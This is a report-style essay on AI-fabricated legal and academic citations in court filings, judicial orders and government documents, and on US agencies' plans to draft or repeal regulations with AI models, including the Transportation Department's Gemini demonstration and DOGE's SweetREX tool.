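In November 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court. According to the Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the citation came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have intended to use AI. Nobody looked the case up in a law database before the hearing. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

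American prosecutors have made similar errors. Pfefferkorn found no such errors by prosecutors in the American part of the database in October 2025. By January 2026, the database included a California appeal court's order requiring prosecutors to explain a filing that cited an invented case and misrepresented another case and a rule.

Errors in a prosecutor's brief are particularly worrying when the other side has no lawyer. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* argues that lawyers have a professional duty to review their opponents' citations. People representing themselves often can't do this because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they lack access to the commercial databases.

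### A firm with a policy and trained staff

Larger firms can afford policies and training, but the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows how little these help if nobody reads the sources. A lawyer in the case chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that after he learned that quotations in his brief did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place.

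The lawyer didn't verify the quotations before filing, and after learning of the problem he corrected the punctuation but not the statements of law. In November 2026 the court fined him $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm. Brinsa observes that someone still had to open the decisions and compare them with the argument.

Other lawyers have misunderstood what their software does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose firm admitted citing nonexistent cases in eight filings. She believed the AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations, but it did neither. Her mistake differs from Schwartz's in that she knew citations needed checking and thought the software had done it.

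### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges and their staff also draft with AI, and an error in an order is more serious than one in a brief because the order has legal force. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. Neals later wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for research. His chambers had issued the opinion without its usual review.

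The database also includes a case from India in which a judge relied on four decisions that do not exist. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh dealt with the case in January 2026.

When a judge makes the error, the parties are the next people who can catch it. Both sides, especially the one that lost, have a strong reason to read an order closely. But a lawyer may hesitate to accuse a judge of inventing a case, and someone without a lawyer may assume that the judge got the law right. Pfefferkorn warns that invented cases cited by lawyers could also end up in court opinions. *Varghese* has not spread this way, but it was the most famous fake in American law and carried a warning on every page.

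### What sanctions courts impose

Most decisions in the database do not end in a fine. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment and 116 record a professional sanction such as a suspension. The payments, which include orders to cover the other side's legal fees, have a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

Courts also use other measures. One federal judge in Georgia ordered a lawyer to take six hours of training and to swear, with every later filing, that he had personally checked all the citations. An Israeli court dismissed a claim. Warnings were the most common outcome in the January sample, appearing in 18 of the 50 entries.

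Courts can penalize similar conduct very differently. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which a dissenting judge of the Seventh Circuit found "an astonishing number" of erroneous and hallucinated citations. He wanted to sanction the lawyer, as the court had done in other recent cases, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

Much of the variation in penalties depends on what lawyers do after someone notices the false citations. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The Oregon court imposed its record penalty in a case where the lawyers had deleted the fake citations but kept the legal claims attached to them, which the court called a cover-up. A Colorado lawyer discovered his false citations before a hearing, kept quiet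 and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

In a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem. He argued that 90% of his citations were accurate, but the court was not persuaded and fined him $5,000 for the hallucinations.

A lawyer who files an invented case and apologises at once can expect a fairly mild response. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit the error, but it probably does less to make them check their citations before filing. An apology also doesn't reduce the burden on everyone else. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false AI citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

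### Have sanctions deterred lawyers?

Sanctions do not appear to have deterred lawyers from citing fabricated cases. *Mata* made headlines around the world in 2023, but the number of American court decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 361 in just over nine months of 2026. In February 2025 a federal judge in Indiana concluded that lighter sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct". Liu and colleagues agree, describing sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied. Some lawyers have repeated the offence after a court caught them.

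The database could record more briefs with invented cases each year even if sanctions worked. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year and one in 100 contains an invented case. Courts could find 100 such briefs. If lawyers later file 100,000 AI-drafted briefs a year and fear of sanctions cuts the rate to one in 250, courts could find 400, four times as many, even though each brief would be less than half as likely to contain an invented case.

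Judges and opponents have also become more alert. In December 2025, eDiscovery Today asked in *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* why, if better detection explained the growth, nobody had found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a fair objection to the idea that Charlotin simply got better at searching, but a weaker one to the idea that judges became more alert. A judge who couldn't find a cited case in 2023 might have blamed a typing error and ignored it, leaving no decision to discover later.

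Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a rough test of whether sanctions deter lawyers. Both groups use AI, but lawyers follow legal news and face professional discipline, including the loss of their licences, so a strong deterrent should have reduced their share of the cases. Lawyers accounted for about 42% of the American cases involving either group in Pfefferkorn's October 2025 data, and about 39% of the cases Charlotin added over the following year. This very small drop gives little support to a strong effect. The test would be misleading, however, if lawyers had taken up AI much faster than the public, because deterrence could then have offset some of the growth in their cases.

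Sanctions can hardly deter people who don't know the risk. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that court guidance for people without lawyers does not mention AI, invented cases or the penalties for citing them. Clear instructions and a free way to look up cases would probably help this group more than fines.

The number of new decisions per quarter has begun to fall, which complicates both readings. As late as October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) described the cases as still growing, but a running total keeps rising even when new decisions slow. Robert reports 462 decisions worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter.

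Part of this fall is probably due to a delay in finding decisions. The database held 690 cases in mid-December 2025. Going by Robert's figures, it now contains about 944 from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added roughly 250 of them later, and only some of those can date from the last two weeks of December. If he is still finding decisions late at a similar rate, the third-quarter figure could eventually match the second-quarter figure. The fourth-quarter figure is even less complete.

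If the fall is real, sanctions may not be the cause. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Liu and colleagues found that the free version of ChatGPT did not improve steadily up to late 2025. The share of false cases fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. But models have improved a great deal since then, and many now search the web before they answer, so Charlotin's explanation is plausible for 2026.

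The errors may also be getting harder for courts to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A model that misdescribes real cases will produce fewer entries in the database than one that invents cases, even if it misleads just as many judges. In *Farris*, the first clue was a file name, which Howe could have changed in a few seconds.

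## Government documents found to cite missing sources

In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found that at least five published government documents, including a national policy on AI, cited missing sources. Government reports and policies usually have no reader before publication with a reason to look up their citations, as opposing lawyers do with a legal brief. The ministers and officials who approve them mostly judge the proposals. The most complete records of these cases come from South Africa and from a US lawsuit over grants to prevent teenage pregnancy.

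### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment on 25 March 2026. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the draft on 10 April and gave the public two months to respond, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) that only a few other African countries, including Egypt and Rwanda, had adopted such policies.

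Two weeks after the draft policy was published, the news site News24 reported that at least six of its 67 references were fabricated, according to explain.co.za's *Mzansi's draft AI policy is being reworked* (2026). DLA Piper puts the figure at at least 10%. Six out of 67 is 9%, so the firm either counted a seventh fabricated reference or rounded up.

The technology magazine Stuff describes two kinds of false reference in the draft. Some named journals that do not exist, and others named real journals that had never published the article. Articles cited in the second way might still exist elsewhere, in which case the references would be misattributed rather than fabricated.

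The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication. He said that internal questions had confirmed that it cited fictitious sources, and that the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. He was inferring the use of AI, and his statement did not name a tool or a drafter. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. In an interview reported in EWN's *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible for Digital Technologies AI gaffe*, he conceded that the department had not been vigilant enough, regardless of any discussions within it.

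Malatsi gave a clearer account in September, and his main admission became the title of Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026). By that account, nobody had checked the references. The department had people responsible for quality assurance, and the draft came before Cabinet twice, but a second approval adds little if neither includes looking up the sources. At a minute each, one person could have looked up all 67 references in a little over an hour. A random sample of ten would have had a 64% chance of including at least one of the six false ones.

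The redraft has been delayed until March 2027, 11 months after the first draft came out. The withdrawal also ended the public comment period about six weeks early. An opinion piece from the University of Johannesburg, *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, criticises the first draft for ignoring problems such as how to validate foreign qualifications that students may have earned with the help of AI. The comment period was meant to collect objections like this, which are unrelated to the bibliography.

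### Seven citations in two US grant notices

Since 2010, the US Congress has funded local programmes that aim to reduce teenage pregnancy. Three quarters of the grant money, called Tier 1, must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The remaining quarter, Tier 2, is for testing new ideas.

On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices, one inviting applications for each tier. Both required grantees to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later HHS began cancelling existing grants, and ended 53 of the 67, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State and two non-profit organisations sued.

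A legal assistant for the plaintiffs checked the notices' sources on 4 July, 11 days after publication. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes the search in a declaration attached to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay* (2026). The assistant pasted the details of each of the seven cited articles into Google and found exact matches for two. For the other five, she checked the journal issue's contents page or the publisher's website, then the authors' publication lists.

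| Article as HHS cited it | Where HHS placed it | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and others, on the causes of unintended pregnancy | *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012 | Apparently does not exist |
| Klaus, on abstinence and fertility awareness | Life Issues Institute, 2004 | Apparently does not exist |
| Polis and Zabin, on fertility knowledge | *Contraception*, 2012 | Wrong journal; similar title elsewhere |
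| Manhart and others, on adolescents' sexual partners | *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | Wrong journal; similar title elsewhere |
| Sinai and others, on fertility awareness methods | *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | Wrong journal; similar title elsewhere |
| O'Donnell, on the definition of health promotion | *American Journal of Health Promotion*, 2009 | Found |
| Hebert-Beirne and others, on pelvic health lessons | *Journal of Pediatric and Adolescent Gynecology*, 2017 | Found |

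The evidence that the Hall article does not exist is very strong. HHS gave its pages as 1 to 8, but the printed articles in that issue start at page 388, and Hall's list of publications does not include it. The evidence is weaker for the Klaus report. The assistant searched the institute's website and the medical publications of a Dr Hanna Klaus, but a small organisation's 2004 report could be missing from both. HHS could have settled the matter by producing a copy.

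The two articles she found exist, but HHS did not cite either for the claims about body literacy in its Tier 1 notice, *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026). It cited O'Donnell's article for a sentence about how people change their lifestyles, and Hebert-Beirne's appears only in the Tier 2 notice. The Tier 1 notice cites five other articles for those claims, and the assistant could not find any of them as cited.

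HHS cited Klaus and Sinai for one of those claims, that girls who receive body literacy education are "much more likely to remain abstinent" than other girls. The footnote on Klaus describes a result, that girls taught fertility awareness started having sex later than girls who were not, but nobody looking for the study could check it.

Two citations look fabricated and three are misattributed, and two of those three would still not support HHS's claims if HHS corrected the journal. In Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers point out that the real Manhart article concerns adults, while HHS cited it on the decisions of adolescents. The real article behind the Sinai citation reviews how well certain methods of family planning work and does not support the claim about abstinence. The lawyers do not make this complaint about the real Polis and Zabin article,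 which is about young adults who believe they are infertile. That is at least close to HHS's point that many young women do not understand their own fertility.

HHS required grantees to submit all their teaching materials for a medical accuracy review before using them. If anyone there had looked up two of the seven articles cited in the notices, chosen at random, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that was not where HHS said it was.

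HHS also made a factual mistake about Hennepin County, according to a declaration by one of the county's health officials. In its letter cancelling the county's grant, HHS gave only one reason, which was that the county used a curriculum called *Love Notes*. The county had considered adding it in 2025 but never did, and its latest application did not list it among the curricula in use. Nobody has linked this error to AI, and an official relying on the previous year's application could easily have made it. Checking the text against its source would have caught the error, as it would have caught the false citations.

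### What weight the citations carried in court

Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August. His reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), which runs to 61 pages. He decided that HHS's new policy was probably arbitrary and capricious, meaning not reasonably explained or supported, and gave three grounds:

- several requirements were too vague for grantees to follow;
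- parts of the policy ran against the evidence, ignored important problems or served aims that Congress had not intended;
- HHS had changed its position without acknowledging or explaining the change.

Under the second ground, Cooper examined six of the new requirements, including body literacy. In one sentence on page 46, he observed that the notices "(remarkably)" referred to studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

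The same paragraph gives other reasons to doubt the requirement. HHS had described a "near absence" of national body literacy standards. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, no pregnancy prevention programme that focused on body literacy also met the other new conditions. That is a serious problem for Tier 1 projects, which have to repeat existing programmes. HHS also gave no reason for requiring every Tier 2 project to include body literacy.

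Cooper would almost certainly have reached the same result if HHS had cited no studies. The false citations made a badly supported requirement look worse, but five other requirements and two other grounds did not depend on them. The case is therefore weak authority for the view that a fabricated citation alone makes an agency's action unlawful. A court would face that question more directly if an agency had explained its policy well but supported one important step with a nonexistent study.

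HealthDay's headline, *Community health grants spared for now after judge finds HHS used fake sources* (2026), is misleading. Judge Cooper wrote that the studies "appear" not to exist. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, had power over them.

Nobody has proved that HHS used AI. The plaintiffs asked the judge to infer it from the pattern of errors, but he only called the pattern a hallmark of AI use. The inference is reasonable because the errors go beyond the wrong journal names that a careless person could easily copy down. Three citations list real groups of authors with slightly altered titles and the wrong journals, and another gives impossible page numbers. Together, these errors look much more like a model generating references without looking them up. Records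 of how HHS drafted the notices could confirm or refute this.

The ruling is also preliminary. Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars HHS from carrying out the policy until he makes a final decision. HHS had not appealed by 1 September, when the parties filed a status report, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). There appears to have been no further ruling since. The government told the court that it could not fully discuss the merits at such short notice, so it may still offer a better defence. But courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so HHS can't defend these notices by finding better studies during the lawsuit. It could, however, issue new notices that cite them.

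### The MAHA report on children's health

HHS had dealt with a similar embarrassment a year earlier, over a report on the causes of poor health in American children that the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission published in May 2025. The commission's 14 members included the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration.

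A week later the non-profit news outlet NOTUS reported that at least seven of the cited sources could not be found, according to BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.'s MAHA Report*. The New York Times' *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025) lists fictitious studies on drug advertising, mental illness and asthma medicines for children. The MAHA report named Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as an author of one paper. She told the Times that such basic failures made her "concerned about the rigor of the report".

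The White House blamed "formatting issues", according to AllSides' *Trump administration 'MAHA' health report cited nonexistent studies* (2025). That doesn't fit the errors, because a formatting fault can garble or misplace a real reference but does not produce a plausible title for a study that nobody carried out. The Washington Post found stronger evidence of AI use in some of the MAHA report's web addresses, which contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. The marker shows that someone used the software to find or format sources, but not how much of the text a model wrote.

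The government posted a corrected version, and HHS said that the substance of the report remained the same.

### Two reports by Deloitte

Governments also buy reports from consultants, in which case both the consultant and the government can check the references. In two 2025 cases involving Deloitte, neither caught the errors before publication.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that its citations credited a colleague with works she had never written. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August. In October the department replaced the report with a corrected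 version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte refunded part of its fee.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with its shortage of health workers. The government released the plan, more than 500 pages long, in May 2025. In November The Independent, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of its citations were to research that did not exist. Some named real researchers as authors of papers they had not written. Deloitte said that it had used AI to support a small number of citations but not to write the plan, and that it would correct them.

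In both cases the drafters acknowledged using AI. For the South African policy, the HHS notices and the MAHA report, outsiders or officials inferred its use from the errors.

### Where the checks failed

| Document | Errors reported | Who was responsible before publication | Who found the errors | Time after publication | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | Fabricated, possibly some misattributed | Department and Cabinet | Journalists | 2 weeks | Withdrawal; redraft slipped to March 2027 |
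| HHS grant notices | Fabricated, misattributed and unsupporting | HHS | Plaintiffs' legal assistant | 11 days | Preliminary injunction, mostly for other reasons |
| MAHA report | Fabricated | 14-member commission | Journalists | 1 week | Corrected version |
| Deloitte, Australia | Fabricated, including a quotation | Deloitte and the department | An academic | Under 2 months | Corrected version and part refund |
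| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Fabricated | Deloitte and the province | Journalists | 6 months | Corrections |

The people who authorized the five documents could have ordered a check of the references. Outsiders found the errors, and they did not need privileged access to do it. The legal assistant in the HHS case used Google and public websites. Rudge had an advantage because he knew his colleague's work, but anyone could have searched a library catalogue for the titles.

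This suggests that the main weakness was in how organisations divided the work. A minister can reasonably assume that officials have checked the sources, and officials can assume the same of a consultant. Another senior approver would probably help little unless someone is specifically assigned to open the sources.

Almost any spot check would have exposed the problem in the HHS notices, because they had few references and many of those were bad. Spot checks would have been much less reliable for the MAHA report, which had more than 500 references. If exactly seven of 500 were false, a reviewer who looked up 30 at random would have had only about a 35% chance of finding at least one.

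The cases can't show how often government documents cite missing sources. They became known because someone found an error, and nobody has counted the documents with sound references published over the same period. They also drew unusual attention, because the MAHA report and the grant notices had determined political opponents and a false reference in an AI policy makes an appealing news story. A technical drainage report with the same errors might go unread for years.

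As a rough comparison, the Columbia University audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 biomedical papers from early 2026. At that rate, a government that published 5,000 referenced documents a year would issue about 18 with at least one fabricated reference. The five known cases, from four countries, could mean that the problem is rare and outsiders usually catch it, or that it is much more common and they usually miss it. An audit of a random sample of government documents could show which is true.

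The cases also provide little evidence about real sources that do not support the claims attached to them. Journalists mostly reported missing sources, whose absence is quick to prove. In the HHS case, the plaintiffs' lawyers also read the three real articles and found problems with two of them.

### Whether the substance stood without the false references

Officials and consultants often reply that false references made no difference to the substance. They can be right, because a recommendation may have other evidence behind it or be a political choice that needs no study. US law similarly requires judges to consider whether an agency's error was prejudicial. One way to test the reply is to delete the false reference and see what still supports the sentence that cited it.

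HHS's defence of the MAHA report is plausible for the most general claims, since plenty of real data show that many American children have chronic illnesses. It is much weaker for particular claims about drug advertising or asthma medicines if their only source was fictitious. Replacing that source with a real one may correct the footnote, but a writer looking for evidence to fit an existing sentence may overlook studies that contradict it.

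Rudge made a similar argument about the Australian report. The department said that the corrections had not changed the recommendations. He observed that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. This is a good reason for suspicion but not proof, because Deloitte had also examined the department's system directly, and findings from that work could be correct even if the references were false. The invented quotation is harder to excuse, because the report used it to describe the law that the system had to follow.

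Deloitte also stood by its recommendations in Newfoundland and Labrador. The Independent reported that the plan's cost-effectiveness analysis used some of the false papers. A province needs that analysis to be right when it decides whether to spend money on bonuses for nurses or on online appointments. Deloitte would be more convincing if it had published each affected calculation without the false source.

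South Africa's is the only one of the five cases in which the person in charge rejected the defence. Malatsi said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's credibility. Yet the defence may be strongest there, because about nine in ten of the references were apparently real and much of a national policy consists of political choices about priorities and institutions. He could have published a corrected list and left the comment period open. But if nobody had checked the bibliography, the department could not have known which other parts of the draft were unreliable, and a model might have written some of the text too. Withdrawal was defensible, but a quick audit of the 67 references and the passages they supported might have saved most of the 11 months.

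The defence fails most clearly for the HHS notices. HHS is free to prefer one approach to teenage pregnancy over another, as Cooper acknowledged, and it doesn't need to cite evidence for a preference. But Congress had reserved the Tier 1 money for programmes with proven results, so HHS needed evidence to make body literacy a condition of receiving it. Without the five faulty citations, the Tier 1 notice contains no study that supports the claims about body literacy.

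## Agencies that draft regulations with AI

In the five cases of missing sources, the drafters either admitted afterwards that they had used AI or never confirmed it. Some governments have openly planned to write rules with AI. Most of what is known about the American plans comes from leaked notes, internal slides and anonymous staff. This is much better evidence of what officials hoped to do than of what the software produced.

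### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation, including division heads and senior lawyers, watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini drafting a regulation. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on the demonstration a month later, using internal records and interviews with six employees. One attendee recalled the presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest.

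The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens a proposed rule to public comment. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of binding federal rules. If so, the draft left out the rule itself. The rule is usually shorter than the explanation that accompanies it, but writing it requires deciding exactly who must do what and by when.

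According to another employee, the presenter called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". A preamble is the part of a regulatory document in which the agency gives its reasons, so a judge reads it if someone sues. The Administrative Conference of the United States (2026), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, proposed best practices for drafting preambles, in light of recent changes in how courts review rules.

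Three people said the presenter showed little concern about hallucinations, because staff would be there to catch them. One employee came away thinking that the job would be "to proofread this machine product".

At a meeting in January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews important rules. Zerzan said that producing a draft with Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, which could leave almost all of the 30 days for checking and revision. But according to the meeting notes, he also said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone", which suggests that he cared more about the number of rules than their quality.

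Zerzan called the department the first agency "fully enabled" to draft rules with AI and the "point of the spear" of a wider effort. But four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies. Two of them were sceptical that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

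### Speed and the people left to check

Supporters of the plan want to save time. A complex regulation can take months or years to write, and a safety rule protects nobody until it takes effect. Much of the work is routine, such as describing the history of an existing rule. Even critics accept part of this case. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, expects the next administration to have a lot of work and fewer staff. He thinks models could help if staff review the output as closely as they would a junior employee's work.

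Employees who objected told ProPublica that rule writers need to know the subject and the relevant statutes, regulations and court decisions, and that some of them have decades of experience. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, so a mistake could injure people. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared using Gemini to having a high school intern write the rules. He left in August 2025, before the plan existed, so he was judging the idea and not the project.

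The department has also lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Losing 7% of its staff makes a drafting tool more attractive but leaves fewer people who could spot a wrong number in a pipeline rule. The remaining staff are also subject to automation bias.

The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a final rule published in April, reinstated procedural reforms that the department had dropped in 2021. A regulation drafted in 20 minutes would still have to follow the same procedures as any other.

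### DOGE's plan to delete half of federal regulations

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk championed, planned to use AI to identify federal regulations to remove. beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* reproduces a Washington Post report on slides dated 1 July 2025. According to the slides, the tool would analyse about 200,000 regulations and flag roughly 100,000 for removal by January 2026, on the ground that no law required them any more. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* adds that agencies were to finish their own lists by 1 September, and that the work would take under four weeks, according to the slides.

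A version of the tool, called SweetREX after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, reached the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The legal group Democracy Forward sued HUD and three other agencies for records on the use of AI to dismantle regulations. In January 2026 the agencies' joint answer, OPM (2026), denied all the allegations they did not specifically admit. In May, FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reported that the group had since obtained HUD's slides and instructions for reviewers.

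The records in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) describe how the software works. It looks up the statutes that a regulation cites as its authority and uses a language model to assess whether a statute requires each section. It puts the findings in a spreadsheet with one row per section, and policy staff mark each finding "agree", "disagree" or "exclude". The software then drafts a proposed rule, along with a "direct final rule", a faster form that agencies use when they expect no serious objections. After the comment period, it groups the comments by argument. Staff select the arguments they want in the final rule, and the software emails them a draft within minutes.

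The instructions favour deletion, describing the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Reviewers should write three or four sentences of justification to keep a section the tool recommends deleting, but need only one to delete a section it recommends keeping. This gives a tired reviewer with hundreds of rows to get through a reason to agree whenever the tool recommends deletion.

The research step is also incomplete, because the software fetches only the statutes that the regulation cites. If another law requires the section, the model may never receive it, and a reviewer would have to search for that law without any hint that it exists. Many lawful regulations are also not strictly required, because Congress often gives an agency a general power and leaves it to choose the details.

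DOGE estimated how long lawyers would spend on an average regulatory section.

| Task | Hours without the tool | Hours with it |
|---|---|---|
| Research what statutes require | 0 | 0 |
| Draft the proposed rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

That is a saving of 96%. The slide's figure is 93%, which matches two other figures FedScoop reports from the presentation, 36 hours and 2.4 hours. Those totals probably include policy staff.

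The comment figures are the least believable. Twelve minutes for 100,000 comments is about 0.007 seconds each, and the ten hours given for unaided lawyers is about a third of a second each. Many comments in mass campaigns are copies, so nobody has to read them all separately, but a former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the review often took weeks even for rushed rules. If DOGE underestimated the human work that badly, the tool might save more time than DOGE claimed, but nobody could check the tool's summary in 12 minutes.

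The plan depended on very short reviews. Reviewing the 100,000 regulations would occupy about 60 lawyers for a year at 1.2 hours per regulation, but 500 lawyers at ten hours.

### Published rules and agency inventories

Ascher and Lewis reported in early 2026, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, that the large number of actions to delete regulations that DOGE had expected to send to OIRA the previous autumn had yet to appear. According to Aida's *Ticking the Boxes*, DOGE has officially disbanded. The White House had never formally endorsed the full plan.

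Nobody appears to have publicly identified a published US regulation as drafted by a model, though some may well exist. One employee briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the Transportation Department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, which was unpublished in January 2026. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists several proposals since then, including one in August on emergency medical kits in airliners. The list gives titles and dates but doesn't show how staff wrote the proposals. The AI-drafted rule could be one of them, or the agency may have dropped it.

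DOGE went further in its slides, crediting the tool with drafting "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations*. If that is true, AI-drafted documents have been in force since 2025, but the claim comes from people promoting the tool, and no one seems to have matched it to particular documents. A person familiar with the released HUD records told FedScoop that neither the records nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, would show whether anyone had used SweetREX to write or rescind a rule. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions.

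Agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses. Ascher reports that several agencies list tools for sorting public comments, and that the Treasury lists one that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents for doing so. HUD's inventory doesn't mention SweetREX, possibly because the department never adopted it. Inventory entries don't show which rules a tool helped to write.

Sorting comments appears to be the most common use so far. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to analyse comments. The Environmental Protection Agency plans to categorise comments with AI, but says people must still supervise the process.

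### A draft compared with the real rule

Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, made what may be the only direct comparison between a rule written by a model and one written by an agency. He gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a Transportation Department proposal on refunds for late baggage and the comments on it. He then asked the model for a final rule and compared it with the one the department had issued.

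The draft looked like a final rule but read more like a summary. It dismissed some comments without explanation and ignored others. It also moved closer to the position of the airlines, which had sent 14 of the roughly 29 comments, while consumer groups had sent four. The department gave airlines 12 hours after a domestic flight to deliver a bag before they owed a refund. Claude gave them 18 hours, counted from when the passenger reported the bag missing.

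Raso then gave the model only four comments, two from airline associations and two from consumer advocates. The domestic deadline went back to 12 hours, and the clock started when the passenger could leave the plane, as in the real rule. He concluded that the number of comments had probably swayed the model, although an agency is supposed to weigh their arguments. Such a model would give people a reason to flood an agency with letters.

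Raso reports only one draft for each set of comments, and a model can give different answers to the same request, so chance could explain some of the difference. The model is also far out of date. Current models write much fuller drafts, and the thin explanations are probably the problem that has most clearly been fixed. It is easy to test whether current models still weigh arguments by how many comments make them, by adding copies of the same argument and seeing whether the draft changes. Raso was more positive about the model's summaries of comments, which generally captured the main points.

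### Laws drafted with AI elsewhere

The clearest case of a law written by a model is a minor ordinance passed in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2023. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged and didn't tell his colleagues where it came from. They passed it unanimously in October, and he revealed its origin after it had taken effect. Rosário said they would not even have voted on it had they known.

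The ordinance was short, dealt with one popular grievance and did not depend on scientific evidence, so the councillors could judge it by reading it. Nobody could check a 300-page aviation rule that way. But the case shows that legislators may not notice that a model wrote a text, and that a drafter may have a reason to hide it.

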